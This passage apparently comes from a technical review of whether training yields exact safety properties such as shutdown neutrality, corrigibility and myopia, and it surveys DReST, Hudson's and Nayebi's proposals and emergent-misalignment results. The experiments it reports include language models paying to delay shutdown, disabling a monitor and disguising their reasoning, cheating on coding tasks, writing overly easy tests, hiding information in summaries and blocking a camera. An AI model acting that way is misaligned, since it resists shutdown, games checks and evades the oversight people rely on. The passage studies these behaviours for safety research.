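Slutzky and colleagues argue that, for the models they studied, their result rules out a strict version of the idea that training always selects the simplest solution that fits the data. If training picked whichever perfect fit had the lowest score on some fixed measure of complexity, adding an example that this solution already fitted would not change the choice, because the example could eliminate competing solutions but not introduce new ones. In the sequence model, adding such examples did change which solution training selected.

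Training may still tend toward simple functions in a looser sense, to a degree that depends on the data. But this tendency would not favour b = 2 over b = 2.0001 unless moving away from 2 made the function measurably more complex.

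## Neutrality about shutdown as a test case

Training gives an agent an exact attitude to shutdown only if the loss or the optimiser corrects departures from it. Armstrong's proposal, *utility indifference*, needs an exact equality, and ordinary reward training does not correct departures from that equality. Thornley's alternative replaces the equality with random choice, and researchers have trained simple agents and language models to choose randomly between earlier and later shutdown. In most of their answers, the language models still gave something up to delay shutdown.

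### Balancing two utilities

Utility indifference uses a correcting term to keep the utility of shutting down equal to the utility of staying on. If staying on is worth 9 and shutting down is worth 5, the term adds 4 to the value of shutting down. If the agent then finds a better plan that raises the value of staying on to 9.3, the term has to rise to 4.3.

A program with access to both utilities can compute the term exactly, but a network that has to learn it will probably be slightly off. If it learns 3.99 instead of 4, staying on is worth 0.01 more than shutting down. An agent that can cut the chance of a button press from 50 to 10 percent without losing utility elsewhere then gains 0.004 by doing so.

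Ordinary reward training does not remove this kind of error. Suppose an agent chooses a long trajectory with probability p and a short one otherwise, and the two earn rewards R_L and R_S. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the agent directly to make well-rewarded choices more likely. On average, they change the log-odds of the long trajectory in proportion to

p(1 − p)(R_L − R_S).

If the long trajectory earns even 0.0001 more reward than the short one, the expected gradient on p, the probability of choosing the long trajectory, is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so p rises toward 1. If the rewards are exactly equal, the expected gradient is zero for every p. Training then neither pulls p toward an even split nor pushes it away, and the randomness of sampling makes p drift.

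Some other methods train a network to predict the reward of each option. If two options have equal rewards, training pushes their predictions toward the same value. But it reproduces any difference just as accurately, so rewards of 5 and 5.01 lead to predictions that differ by 0.01.

Exact indifference would also have drawbacks. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an exactly indifferent agent would act as if shutdown were impossible. It would therefore have no reason to keep its shutdown button working.

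### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley instead proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose an agent always chooses a long trajectory with two coins over a long one with one coin, but chooses at random between either of these and a short trajectory with one coin. Adding a coin to the one-coin long trajectory then makes the agent prefer it to the original, but not to the short one.

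An exactly indifferent agent would prefer the improved option after that improvement. If an agent still has no preference, decision theorists call this a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so the theorems about agents with complete preferences do not apply to it.

The choice also does not have to be 50-50. Thornley and colleagues count a person who chooses X over Y 60 percent of the time as lacking a preference. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 therefore meets the target, and because this range is open, small changes to the weights do not move the probability out of it.

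Taken literally, this definition counts too many cases as a lack of preference in language models. A model that samples its answers normally gives every option some positive probability, so it would have no preferences, even those it should have between trajectories of the same length. In practice, we need a cut-off. If we count anything above 95 percent as a preference, probabilities from 5 to 95 percent count as a lack of preference. Both parts of POST then allow a range of probabilities rather than requiring an exact value.

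### From random choice to leaving the button alone

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues answer that deployed agents will rarely face a choice between two certain lifespans. A competent agent never treats a possible lifespan as having probability zero, so its actions only change how likely each lifespan is. Resisting might raise the chance of a long lifespan from 1 to 99 percent, but both a long and a short lifespan remain possible either way.

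The argument then depends on a principle about odds, which Thornley and colleagues illustrate with an ice cream shop. The shop gives you free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel towards one flavour. You would not pay, because you do not prefer that flavour to the others.

An agent that satisfies POST, this principle and some other conditions never gives up utility to shift probability between trajectory lengths, a property Thornley and colleagues call *Neutrality*. Resisting shutdown almost always means giving up some utility, so such an agent almost never resists. Thornley proves a stronger version, in which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths.

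A test question for language models shows the difference this makes. A model has to write a legal brief. There is a 65 percent chance that it will be shut down early, in which case the brief would score 3, and a 35 percent chance that it will be shut down late, in which case the brief would score 9. The model can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 percent, but this lowers both scores by 2.

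| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 3 (65%) | 9 (35%) | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 1 (25%) | 7 (75%) | 5.50 |

A model that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral model does not, because the script makes the brief worse no matter when shutdown comes.

An agent only needs to be roughly neutral to leave the odds alone. Suppose it values an action using the true odds with weight α and the original odds with weight 1 − α, so a fully neutral agent has α = 0. Leaving the odds alone is worth 5.10 whatever α is, while writing the script is worth 3.10 + 2.40α. The agent therefore writes the script only if α is above 0.83.

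But if the script lowered each score by only 0.01, it would be worth 5.09 + 2.40α, and the agent would write it for any α above about 0.004. A fully neutral agent would still refuse, but when resistance lowers the scores this little, a tiny departure from neutrality is again enough to make the agent resist.

Thornley and colleagues give a reason to expect exact neutrality from competent agents. If an agent chooses randomly between trajectory lengths when choosing requires no resources, but spends resources to shift the odds at other times, it wastes those resources. It could have made the same shift without spending any by changing the choices that require none. Training tends to remove such waste, but only when it noticeably lowers the reward, so the pressure toward neutrality is weakest when resisting shutdown takes few resources.

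### Discounting repeated lengths

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment. In round i, its reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here c is the agent's score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, N is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so each repetition lowers the reward. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory worth as much as the best long one.

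With two lengths, two rounds and λ = 0.9, an agent that always gets the best score for the length it chooses earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns 0.949 if it repeats the first length and 1.054 if it switches.

The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, and every round looks the same to it, so it has to choose the long trajectory with the same probability p in both rounds. An agent that could remember the first round would always switch lengths in the second. Without memory, the agent chooses the same length twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest when p is one half. Choosing each length with equal probability earns 2.001 on average over the two rounds, while always choosing the same length earns 1.949.

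In some long series, a policy earns more by splitting its choices unevenly, although Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that an even split is best in any series of two or more rounds. With λ = 0.9 and 64 rounds, as in their experiments, an even split earns 66.9 on average, while choosing one length 30 percent of the time earns 67.6. Because the less common length has been chosen fewer times, choosing it late in the series earns a large reward. With 32 rounds and the same λ, the even split is best.

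Training can still lead to an even split in a long series. If each update credits a choice only with the reward from its own round, rewards for the more common length are discounted more heavily on average, so updates make that length less common. This may be why the agents in the experiments ended up close to an even split.

### Near-equality is enough

The DReST reward is smooth, so it pulls only weakly near an even split. If d is the distance of p from one half, the two-round example has an expected total of

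2.001 − 0.21d².

A split of 44 to 56 lowers this total by only about 0.04 percent. The slope also shrinks to zero at the even split, as it does for a squared penalty, so any other influence that favors one side moves the best split away from even. If an error in m makes the best long trajectory worth 1.01 instead of 1, the best split in the example becomes about 55 to 45.

The standard measure of success is just as flat. Thornley and colleagues score neutrality by the *Shannon entropy* of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this is

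−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits evenly. A split of 44 to 56 scores 0.99. Even a score of 0.999 allows a split of about 48 to 52.

Errors of this size could make utility indifference fail, but POST allows them, because an agent that chooses the long trajectory 55 percent of the time still chooses at random.

### Agents that collect coins

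Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents, which stored a separate set of action probabilities for each situation instead of using a neural network. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins. By default, a round ended after four steps, but stepping on a button added four more, which gave the agent enough time to reach the most valuable coin. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins.

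The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and had an average entropy score of 0.199, equivalent to a split of about 3 to 97. The DReST agents scored 0.9945, equivalent to about 46 to 54. *Usefulness*, the share of available coins that an agent collects given the length it chose, was 0.90 for the DReST agents and 0.94 for the ordinary ones.

In another test, the researchers left out the division by m and varied the value of one of two coins. The entropy score stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 11 to 89, when that coin was worth between one-tenth and ten times as much as the other. Developers therefore need only a rough estimate of m to get random choice, though they would need an exact one to get an even split.

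*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, using two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. On the new grids, the DReST agents had average entropy scores of 0.75 and 0.77, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length, 74 percent compared with 67 and 64 percent for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

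They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best long trajectory 436 times and the best short one 564 times. If a fair coin were flipped 1,000 times, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the model was close to even but measurably favored short trajectories.

### Language models that can delay shutdown

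These tests measured how randomly agents chose between fixed lengths, but the safety argument depends on whether agents will give something up to change the odds of each length. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that, on questions like the one about the legal brief, DReST reduced the average probability of giving something up to delay shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B.

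The October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaced these results, because the order of the answer options had partly caused them. For example, a model that favours whichever option comes first can look neutral for reasons unrelated to shutdown. The new experiments used four other models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering.

The researchers trained each model on 2,048 questions that asked it to choose when it would be shut down and how well it would do a task. In every training question, the chosen time was certain. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same questions with an ordinary reward for the task score. They repeated each kind of training five times, then tested the models on new kinds of task.

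The main test had 500 questions in which delaying shutdown lowered the score at each possible shutdown time but raised the expected score. A follow-up test had 300 questions in which the expected gain was small. Each cell gives the average result after ordinary training, then after DReST:

| Model | Entropy score | Paid to delay shutdown, main test | Paid to delay shutdown, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
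| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The entropy scores are better than they look because the researchers estimated them from only eight answers per question. With so few answers, choosing each option with equal probability would score only about 0.90 on average. Nearly all the randomness also remained when the options stayed in the same order.

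DReST made all four models give something up to delay shutdown less often, but on the main test every model still did so in about two-thirds or more of its answers. An agent that mixes true and original odds would write the script in the legal-brief question only if it gave the true odds at least 83 percent of the weight, so these models were far from neutral on most questions.

Some of the reduction could be noise, since making every choice more random would also pull a rate of 87 percent toward 50. But two models fell below 50 percent when the gain was small, which extra randomness alone cannot explain. The models still made sensible choices on control questions. They changed the odds in 95 to 100 percent of answers when this improved the score at a given shutdown time, and in only 3 to 8 percent when it lowered both that score and the expected score.

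Another test changed how the untrained Qwen model sampled its answers, to make it more random. This barely affected how often the model paid to delay shutdown. However, no setting made it as random as DReST did, so the comparison does not fully separate neutrality from randomness.

### Which property attracts training

The experiments are good evidence that training with DReST moves models towards choosing randomly between trajectory lengths. The four language models started with entropy scores between 0.03 and 0.23, and DReST raised the average for each to between 0.65 and 0.88. Training the same models with the ordinary reward brought their scores to between 0.02 and 0.06. Random choice is therefore a loss-favoured structure, but this depends on the DReST reward, so further training with an ordinary reward could undo the randomness.

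POST's target has nonzero volume, so the measure-zero objection does not apply to it. The experiments did not produce an exactly even split, which the design does not require, so they do not show that training can reach an exact equality.

The evidence for Neutrality is much weaker. The training questions never let models sacrifice anything to make one length more likely, so the reward did not directly discourage this behaviour. It decreased as random choice increased, but the two were only loosely linked. In many of their answers, the trained models chose randomly between lengths when no sacrifice was involved, then made a sacrifice to make one length more likely, a pattern that Thornley and colleagues expect competent agents to avoid.

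More capable agents may be less wasteful, and training on questions with uncertain shutdown times might correct the problem directly. The current results show agents moving toward Neutrality, but not that training converges to it.

### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. He describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both of the game's coins, while a DReST agent presses it only about half the time. The DReST agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because that score compares it only with other agents that chose the same length.

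Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail for it, you will be richer if you don't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the DReST agent does as well as it can with whatever length it gets, but ignores that it could have chosen a better one.

Thorstad adds that putting more coins on the long path can make the loss as large as one likes. This is true of the number of coins lost, but not of the share of the maximum. If the long path has 100 coins and the short one has 1, an agent that splits evenly collects 50.5 on average, just over half the maximum. With two lengths, the loss is always less than half. With ten lengths and coins on only one, an agent that chooses evenly would lose 90 percent.

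Thornley and colleagues have not directly answered Thorstad, but their earlier work contains a partial reply. They expect deployed agents to face uncertain lifespans, and a neutral agent in that situation would not pick its lifespan at random. Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that they cannot affect their chance of dying at each moment. That person would still have reason to work hard and plan ahead.

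The reply reduces the loss but does not remove it. If the script in the legal-brief question lowered each score by only 0.01, writing it would raise the expected score from 5.10 to 7.49, but a neutral model would still refuse to write it. That loss comes from the same disposition that is supposed to keep the model from resisting shutdown. The loss matters less if people decide how long the model runs, since they can keep it running when the extra time is worthwhile.

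Whether the drawbacks of this training are justified also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance needs further assumptions that its defenders have not established. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score leaves out the benefit of choosing a better length, and they plan to measure how well neutral agents perform overall.

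## Corrigibility and myopia as test cases

A corrigible AI system accepts correction, which includes letting its developers change its goals, retrain it or shut it down. Some researchers think developers only need to get close to corrigibility, because a nearly corrigible system would help them make it fully corrigible. *Myopia* is an exact property, since it means giving zero weight to effects beyond the current step. At least one design for corrigible agents relies on it.

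### A system that helps to correct itself

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Paul Christiano's argument about an agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly. The agent still knows that the overseer would want it to understand those preferences better, so it prefers to build successors that match them more closely. Christiano concludes that a whole neighbourhood of possible preferences leads to the same outcome.

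Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist any change that would make it worse at that. Harms expects an almost corrigible AI with no second goal to help its developers make it more corrigible.

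Harms called even this plan "extremely dangerous" in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Harms said that training also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources, which works against corrigibility. Essentially no one had tested the plan with benchmarks or training runs.

Neither version is a knife-edge design. A near miss is safe as long as the system still cooperates with the people correcting it.

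### Why this is not an attractor of gradient descent

Christiano and Harms describe an attractor in a loop between an AI and its developers. In each round, the developers test a version of the AI for faults and change the training, and the AI either helps or hinders them. Each round contains a whole training run. In gradient descent, a round is a single update to the weights, and any correction comes from the loss or the optimiser.

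Suppose d measures how far a version is from full corrigibility. Each round halves d but adds 0.01 of new error because the next version is more capable. Then d settles at 0.02, since half of 0.02 plus 0.01 is 0.02. The loop corrects departures, but full corrigibility is not invariant, so d never stays at zero. If versions with d above 0.3 hide their faults, the correction stops working above that level.

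The two kinds of attractor can exist separately. A flawed reward might make gradient descent converge to the wrong value, d = 0.2, in every run, whatever the initial weights. The developers can then change the reward so that the next run converges to 0.1. If a language model readily reports its own faults, that is therefore some evidence for the loop, but it does not show that gradient descent reduces departures from corrigibility within a run. Likewise, theorems about margins or sparse weights do not show whether developers will notice a fault.

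### Faults that tests cannot detect

In December 2025, Jeremy Gillen argued in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the loop will fix the faults developers can detect and then stop making progress. Gillen compares the developers to someone who has to build a cargo ship that will survive ocean storms after ten years of wear but can test it only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks and drag but not what a storm does to rusted bolts, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

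The hard test for an AI comes after it has carried out large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. One of Gillen's examples is a mind that seeks approval from an imagined overseer, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would behave well in every test while people knew more, then stop deferring once it believed it had overtaken them.

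The two-parameter example has the same structure. Its loss depended only on the sum of the parameters, so gradient descent corrected the sum and left the difference unchanged. Retraining can also make a fault harder to find. If developers train against each bad behaviour they see, this may remove the underlying fault, or it may only teach the AI to pass the tests.

Commenters raised several objections:

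- *The AI could give a warning.* An AI might flag a problem as it begins to encounter it, much as people who leave a religion often have doubts in stages. Gillen agreed that this could work for gradual changes, such as a slowly growing belief that the overseer knows less. But Gillen expected many changes to be fast, because an AI that notices a habit it does not endorse may drop the habit at once.
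- *The AI might be corrigible underneath.* One commenter asked whether the argument assumes that it is not. Gillen answered that this is closer to a conclusion, because many different designs pass the same tests and nothing in the process selects the right one.
- *The AI could take over the work.* A capable, nearly aligned AI would keep learning what people want and correct more of its own mistakes. Gillen replied that such an agent stops deferring once it is confident enough, so an error in how it learns could become permanent. The commenter thought that a good reasoner would always reconsider after enough surprising evidence.

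Gillen describes the answer to the second objection as a generalised counting argument, so it does not show which of the designs training tends to produce. Gillen's case is strongest where training is neutral between a sound design and a flawed one, because then neither gradient descent nor the developers would correct the flaw.

Gillen goes further and considers this path "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen bases that estimate on a list of ways a hypothetical AI could pass every test and still go wrong, but admits that this method is very rough and could exaggerate the risk. Gillen also agrees that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds somewhat. Harms is more hopeful. According to *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Harms considers corrigibility the most plausible route to a superintelligence that people can control, while Gillen doubts that an early attempt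 would produce better behaviour.

### Hudson's goals that accept updates

Another approach is to design a goal that stays corrigible when an agent learns it imperfectly. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if a guarantee that it would survive every authorised update would never change which actions are best. An agent with such a goal has nothing to gain by blocking updates. Hudson's method turns almost any goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

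1. The reward for an action becomes its predicted long-run value under the original goal. The agent receives this reward immediately and ignores all later rewards.
2. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. Refusing is free, so the agent has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them.
3. Both versions earn the value predicted for refusing.
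4. The accepting version also earns a bonus, β.

If Q(a, refuse) is the predicted value of taking action a and refusing updates, the rewards are

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse) and R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + β.

In one of Hudson's examples, an agent has to cross a tile that may request a shutdown before it reaches its target. A button off the direct route disables the requests. Suppose the tile makes a request 90 percent of the time, the direct route is worth 24 without a shutdown, and the detour to the button is worth 19. With a bonus of 8, the values are:

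| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 24 | 24 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 2.4 | 32 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 19 | 19 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 19 | 27 |

The original goal favours refusing, while the transformed goal favours going directly and accepting. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before an update is requested, provided the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

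Utility indifference requires two values to be equal, but here the best option's value is 5 higher than the next best. The agent still chooses the best option if each of the four estimates is off by up to 2.5, so errors this small are safe in this example.

The size of that lead depends on how much interfering lowers the value. If the detour to the button lowered it by only 0.01, an error of about that size could make the agent press the button. Hudson points out that the transformation does not discourage the agent from preventing updates in ways that don't lower the value, so developers have to make interference lower it at least slightly.

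Small departures from myopia matter in the same way. Suppose the agent gives later rewards a weight of γ instead of zero, and a shutdown would deprive it of later rewards worth 32. If it goes directly and accepts, it loses 0.9 × 32γ, or 28.8γ, compared with pressing the button first. The detour to the button loses it 5, so it presses the button when γ is above 0.17. If the detour reduced the reward by only 0.01, any γ above about 0.0003 would be enough. A larger bonus would not prevent this, because an agent that has disabled the requests can still choose the accepting version and collect the bonus.

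Hudson also shows that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can be indifferent to interruptions partway through an action only if its goal is exactly myopic and rewards the action itself, whatever its outcome.

Hudson tested the method in a small grid world, with 64 runs for each of five training methods. The tile issued a shutdown request 90 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, agents accepted shutdown in 89 percent of runs, while none of the other methods exceeded 10 percent. Agents that had no option to refuse usually pressed the button first.

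Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests and they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 percent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 percent. The models still cheated 92 percent of the time because the transformed goal does not discourage cheating.

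The language-model result shows that models can follow a transformed goal when someone states it exactly. Hudson leaves the question of whether training would instil that goal to future experiments.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety failure.

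Suppose the weights are 34, 25, 17, 12 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective, and acting without approval scores −1. Truthfulness also scores 1 or −1, irreversible effects score between −1 and 0, and the task scores between −1 and 1. Waiting does not affect the switch, so the lowest possible total for an agent that waits is

34 − 17 − 12 − 1 = 4.

The highest possible total for an agent that acts without approval is

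−34 + 17 + 1 = −16.

Waiting is therefore better by at least 20.

This margin limits how often an imperfect agent can fail. If the agent acts without approval with probability P, it could gain at least 20P by waiting instead. An agent whose total is within ε of the best possible therefore has P of at most ε/20. Nayebi combines this limit with similar ones for lying and for irreversible steps:

P(failure) ≤ ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

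Here Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the three margins, and ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned total. If every irreversible step incurs the full penalty, the margins in the example are 20, 20 and 10, so the limit is ε/5. A small error leads to a small probability of failure, so a near miss is not automatically unsafe.

However, the errors have to be very small. The weights add up to 89, so if the agent learns each objective to within 0.01, its total can be off by up to 0.89. Even with perfect planning, the upper limit on the probability of failure is then 71 percent. To bring that limit below 1 percent, the agent would have to learn each objective to within about 0.0001. Increasing all the weights by the same factor does not help, because the errors grow with them.

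Nayebi's theorem needs a limit on the largest errors in any situation, but the abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is what training usually reduces. A mean-squared error of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of 1 in one situation out of 10,000, and the agent might fail in that situation.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps, but only for agents that care very little about the future. Let γ be the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later, and let S be the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its highest possible score. Every margin has to exceed

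2Sγ/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.95, a typical value in reinforcement learning, this is 38S, but no margin can be larger than 2S. The required order of the weights always keeps the smallest margin below S/5, so the theorem applies only if γ is below 1/11, which means that a reward one step later counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one.

At such low values of γ, a late failure barely lowers the agent's total, so an agent can be close to optimal and still fail near the end. The upper bound on the probability of failure therefore grows at least elevenfold with each additional step. For a ten-step task, it is more than two billion times as large as for a single step. The theorem cannot rule out failure on longer tasks unless the errors are almost zero, but it does not show that the agent would fail.

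### Is zero weight on the future an attractor?

Hudson's design requires myopia, and Nayebi's multi-step theorem requires something close to it. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

and Hudson defines a myopic goal as one with γ = 0. A developer can set γ to exactly zero in the training program, but this does not put a zero in the network. The trained agent may still give some weight, w, to the later effects of its choices. For the agent to be myopic, w has to be zero as well.

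An L1 penalty can hold a weight at exactly zero, but training on immediate reward has a weaker effect. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B. A's advantage in immediate reward, x, is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A's advantage in later effects, z, is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x. The agent chooses A when x + wz is positive. For w between 0 and 1, it loses an average of

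w²/4

in immediate reward per choice. Training therefore pushes w towards zero, but the push fades as w shrinks, as it does with a squared penalty. At w = 0.01, the loss is only 0.000025. If something else in training rewards w at a rate of 0.01 per unit, w settles at 0.02.

In other training environments, nothing pushes w towards zero. If the immediate rewards of the two options always differ by at least 0.1, any w below 0.1 leads to the same choices as zero. If the option with the higher immediate reward always has the better later effects too, no positive w ever changes a choice. If the agent's actions have no later effects, w does not change its behaviour. In these cases myopia is a neutral structure, because an agent with a small positive w gets the same training reward as one with w at zero.

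Hudson suggests that it is just as reasonable to treat myopia as the default and to expect long-term goals to appear only if training rewards them. This may be a fair guess about where an agent starts. But if training neither rewards nor penalizes myopia, it will not remove a concern for the future that the agent already has.

Whether a small w is dangerous depends on the size of the later effect. With w = 0.001, an agent would give up at most 0.001 of immediate reward for a later effect of size 1, but up to 1 for an effect of size 1,000, the largest difference in immediate reward in the example being 1.

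### Hidden incentives

Training can also reward long-range influence by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its future self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and defecting raises its reward now but lowers it at the next step. The researchers set γ to zero, so a myopic agent should always defect.

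Some agents cooperated anyway, including some trained with *Q-learning*, in which the agent estimates the reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

A likely reason is that the agent tends to repeat its actions. Suppose cooperating lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next one by 3, and the agent repeats its previous action 90 percent of the time. When it cooperates, it has usually just cooperated, so its average reward is 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. When it defects, it has usually just defected, so its average reward is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Cooperating seems better, even though defecting always earns 1 more at the current step, because the estimated value of the current action includes the delayed effect of the previous one.

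An outer selection process can have the same effect. In *population-based training*, a program trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. With the same payoffs, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 per step and one that always defects earns 0, so the program copies the cooperator, even though each agent's own updates favour defecting. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of training could also produce cooperation. In a simulation of content recommendation, it led systems to improve their results partly by changing which users they had and what those users liked.

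The remedy was to move the agents between copies of the environment during training, so that the delayed benefit of an action went to a different agent. Both methods then passed the test. In the example, this change would break the link between an agent's current action and the previous one, so defecting would earn 1 more on average.

Setting γ to zero is therefore not enough to make training myopic. The way a program gathers experience or selects between agents can provide the small extra reward that moves w away from zero.

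### Myopic training with an overseer's approval

A purely myopic agent would be of little use for tasks in which early steps matter only because of what they make possible later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval score for how useful the step seems for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps do not affect the training of earlier ones. Hudson's method is similar, but uses the AI's own prediction of long-run value instead of a person's.

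The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses an early step to set up an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy.
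- A language model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hide information in the summary that it was supposed to leave out.
- An agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes.

Myopic training with approval largely avoided these strategies. In the coding task, suppose easy tests guarantee a pass, while careful tests lead to a pass 60 percent of the time. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they earn 1 on average instead of 0.6. If the overseer gives the easy tests an approval score of 0.2 and the careful ones 0.9, myopic training favours the careful tests, because the later pass no longer counts towards the reward for writing tests.

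The correction here comes from the approval score. If the overseer could not tell the easy tests from the careful ones, both would earn the same score. Training would favour neither, and a model that already preferred easy tests could keep that preference. The method removes the reward for a multi-step hack, but it penalises the hack only if the overseer disapproves of one of the steps.

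## Which safety-relevant structures language-model training favours

Implicit bias can affect how safely language models behave, but the evidence is for strong tendencies rather than exact properties. In the clearest case, a harmful one, models trained on bad advice about one subject often start to misbehave on others, because a broad change fits the data more easily than a narrow one. Other experiments examine how long safe behaviour lasts under further training, and what training removes when it penalises a model's written reasoning.

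### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Developers *pretrain* a language model to predict a huge body of text, then *fine-tune* it on much less data to make it helpful and safe. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned such models further on insecure code, and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60 percent of its answers to medical questions, and about 40 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. At a dilution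 of 1 to 12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

The researchers had to penalise changes on other subjects to get a model that misbehaved only on medical questions. The penalty was the *KL divergence* (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the new and original models' answers on those subjects. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

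They then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three forms of fine-tuning. One added a single vector to the model's internal activations, and the others added matrices of rank 1 or rank 32 to its weights. The results agreed:

| Test | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the added parameters at which the loss is lowest | Smaller | Usually larger |
| Lowest loss on the bad medical advice | Lower | Higher |
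| Rise in loss when noise perturbs the added parameters | Slower | Faster |

The narrow models became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow.

### Why the broad solution wins

The difference in norm resembles the earlier linear regression example, in which gradient descent from (0, 0) fitted w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 at the minimum-norm point, (1, 2). Suppose the strength of bad advice is w₁ + 2w₂ on medical questions and 2w₂ on every other subject. The same run then fits a strength of 5 on medical questions and produces a strength of 4 on other subjects, although no training example involved them. The solution (5, 0) limits bad advice to medical questions and fits equally well, but its norm is 5 instead of 2.24.

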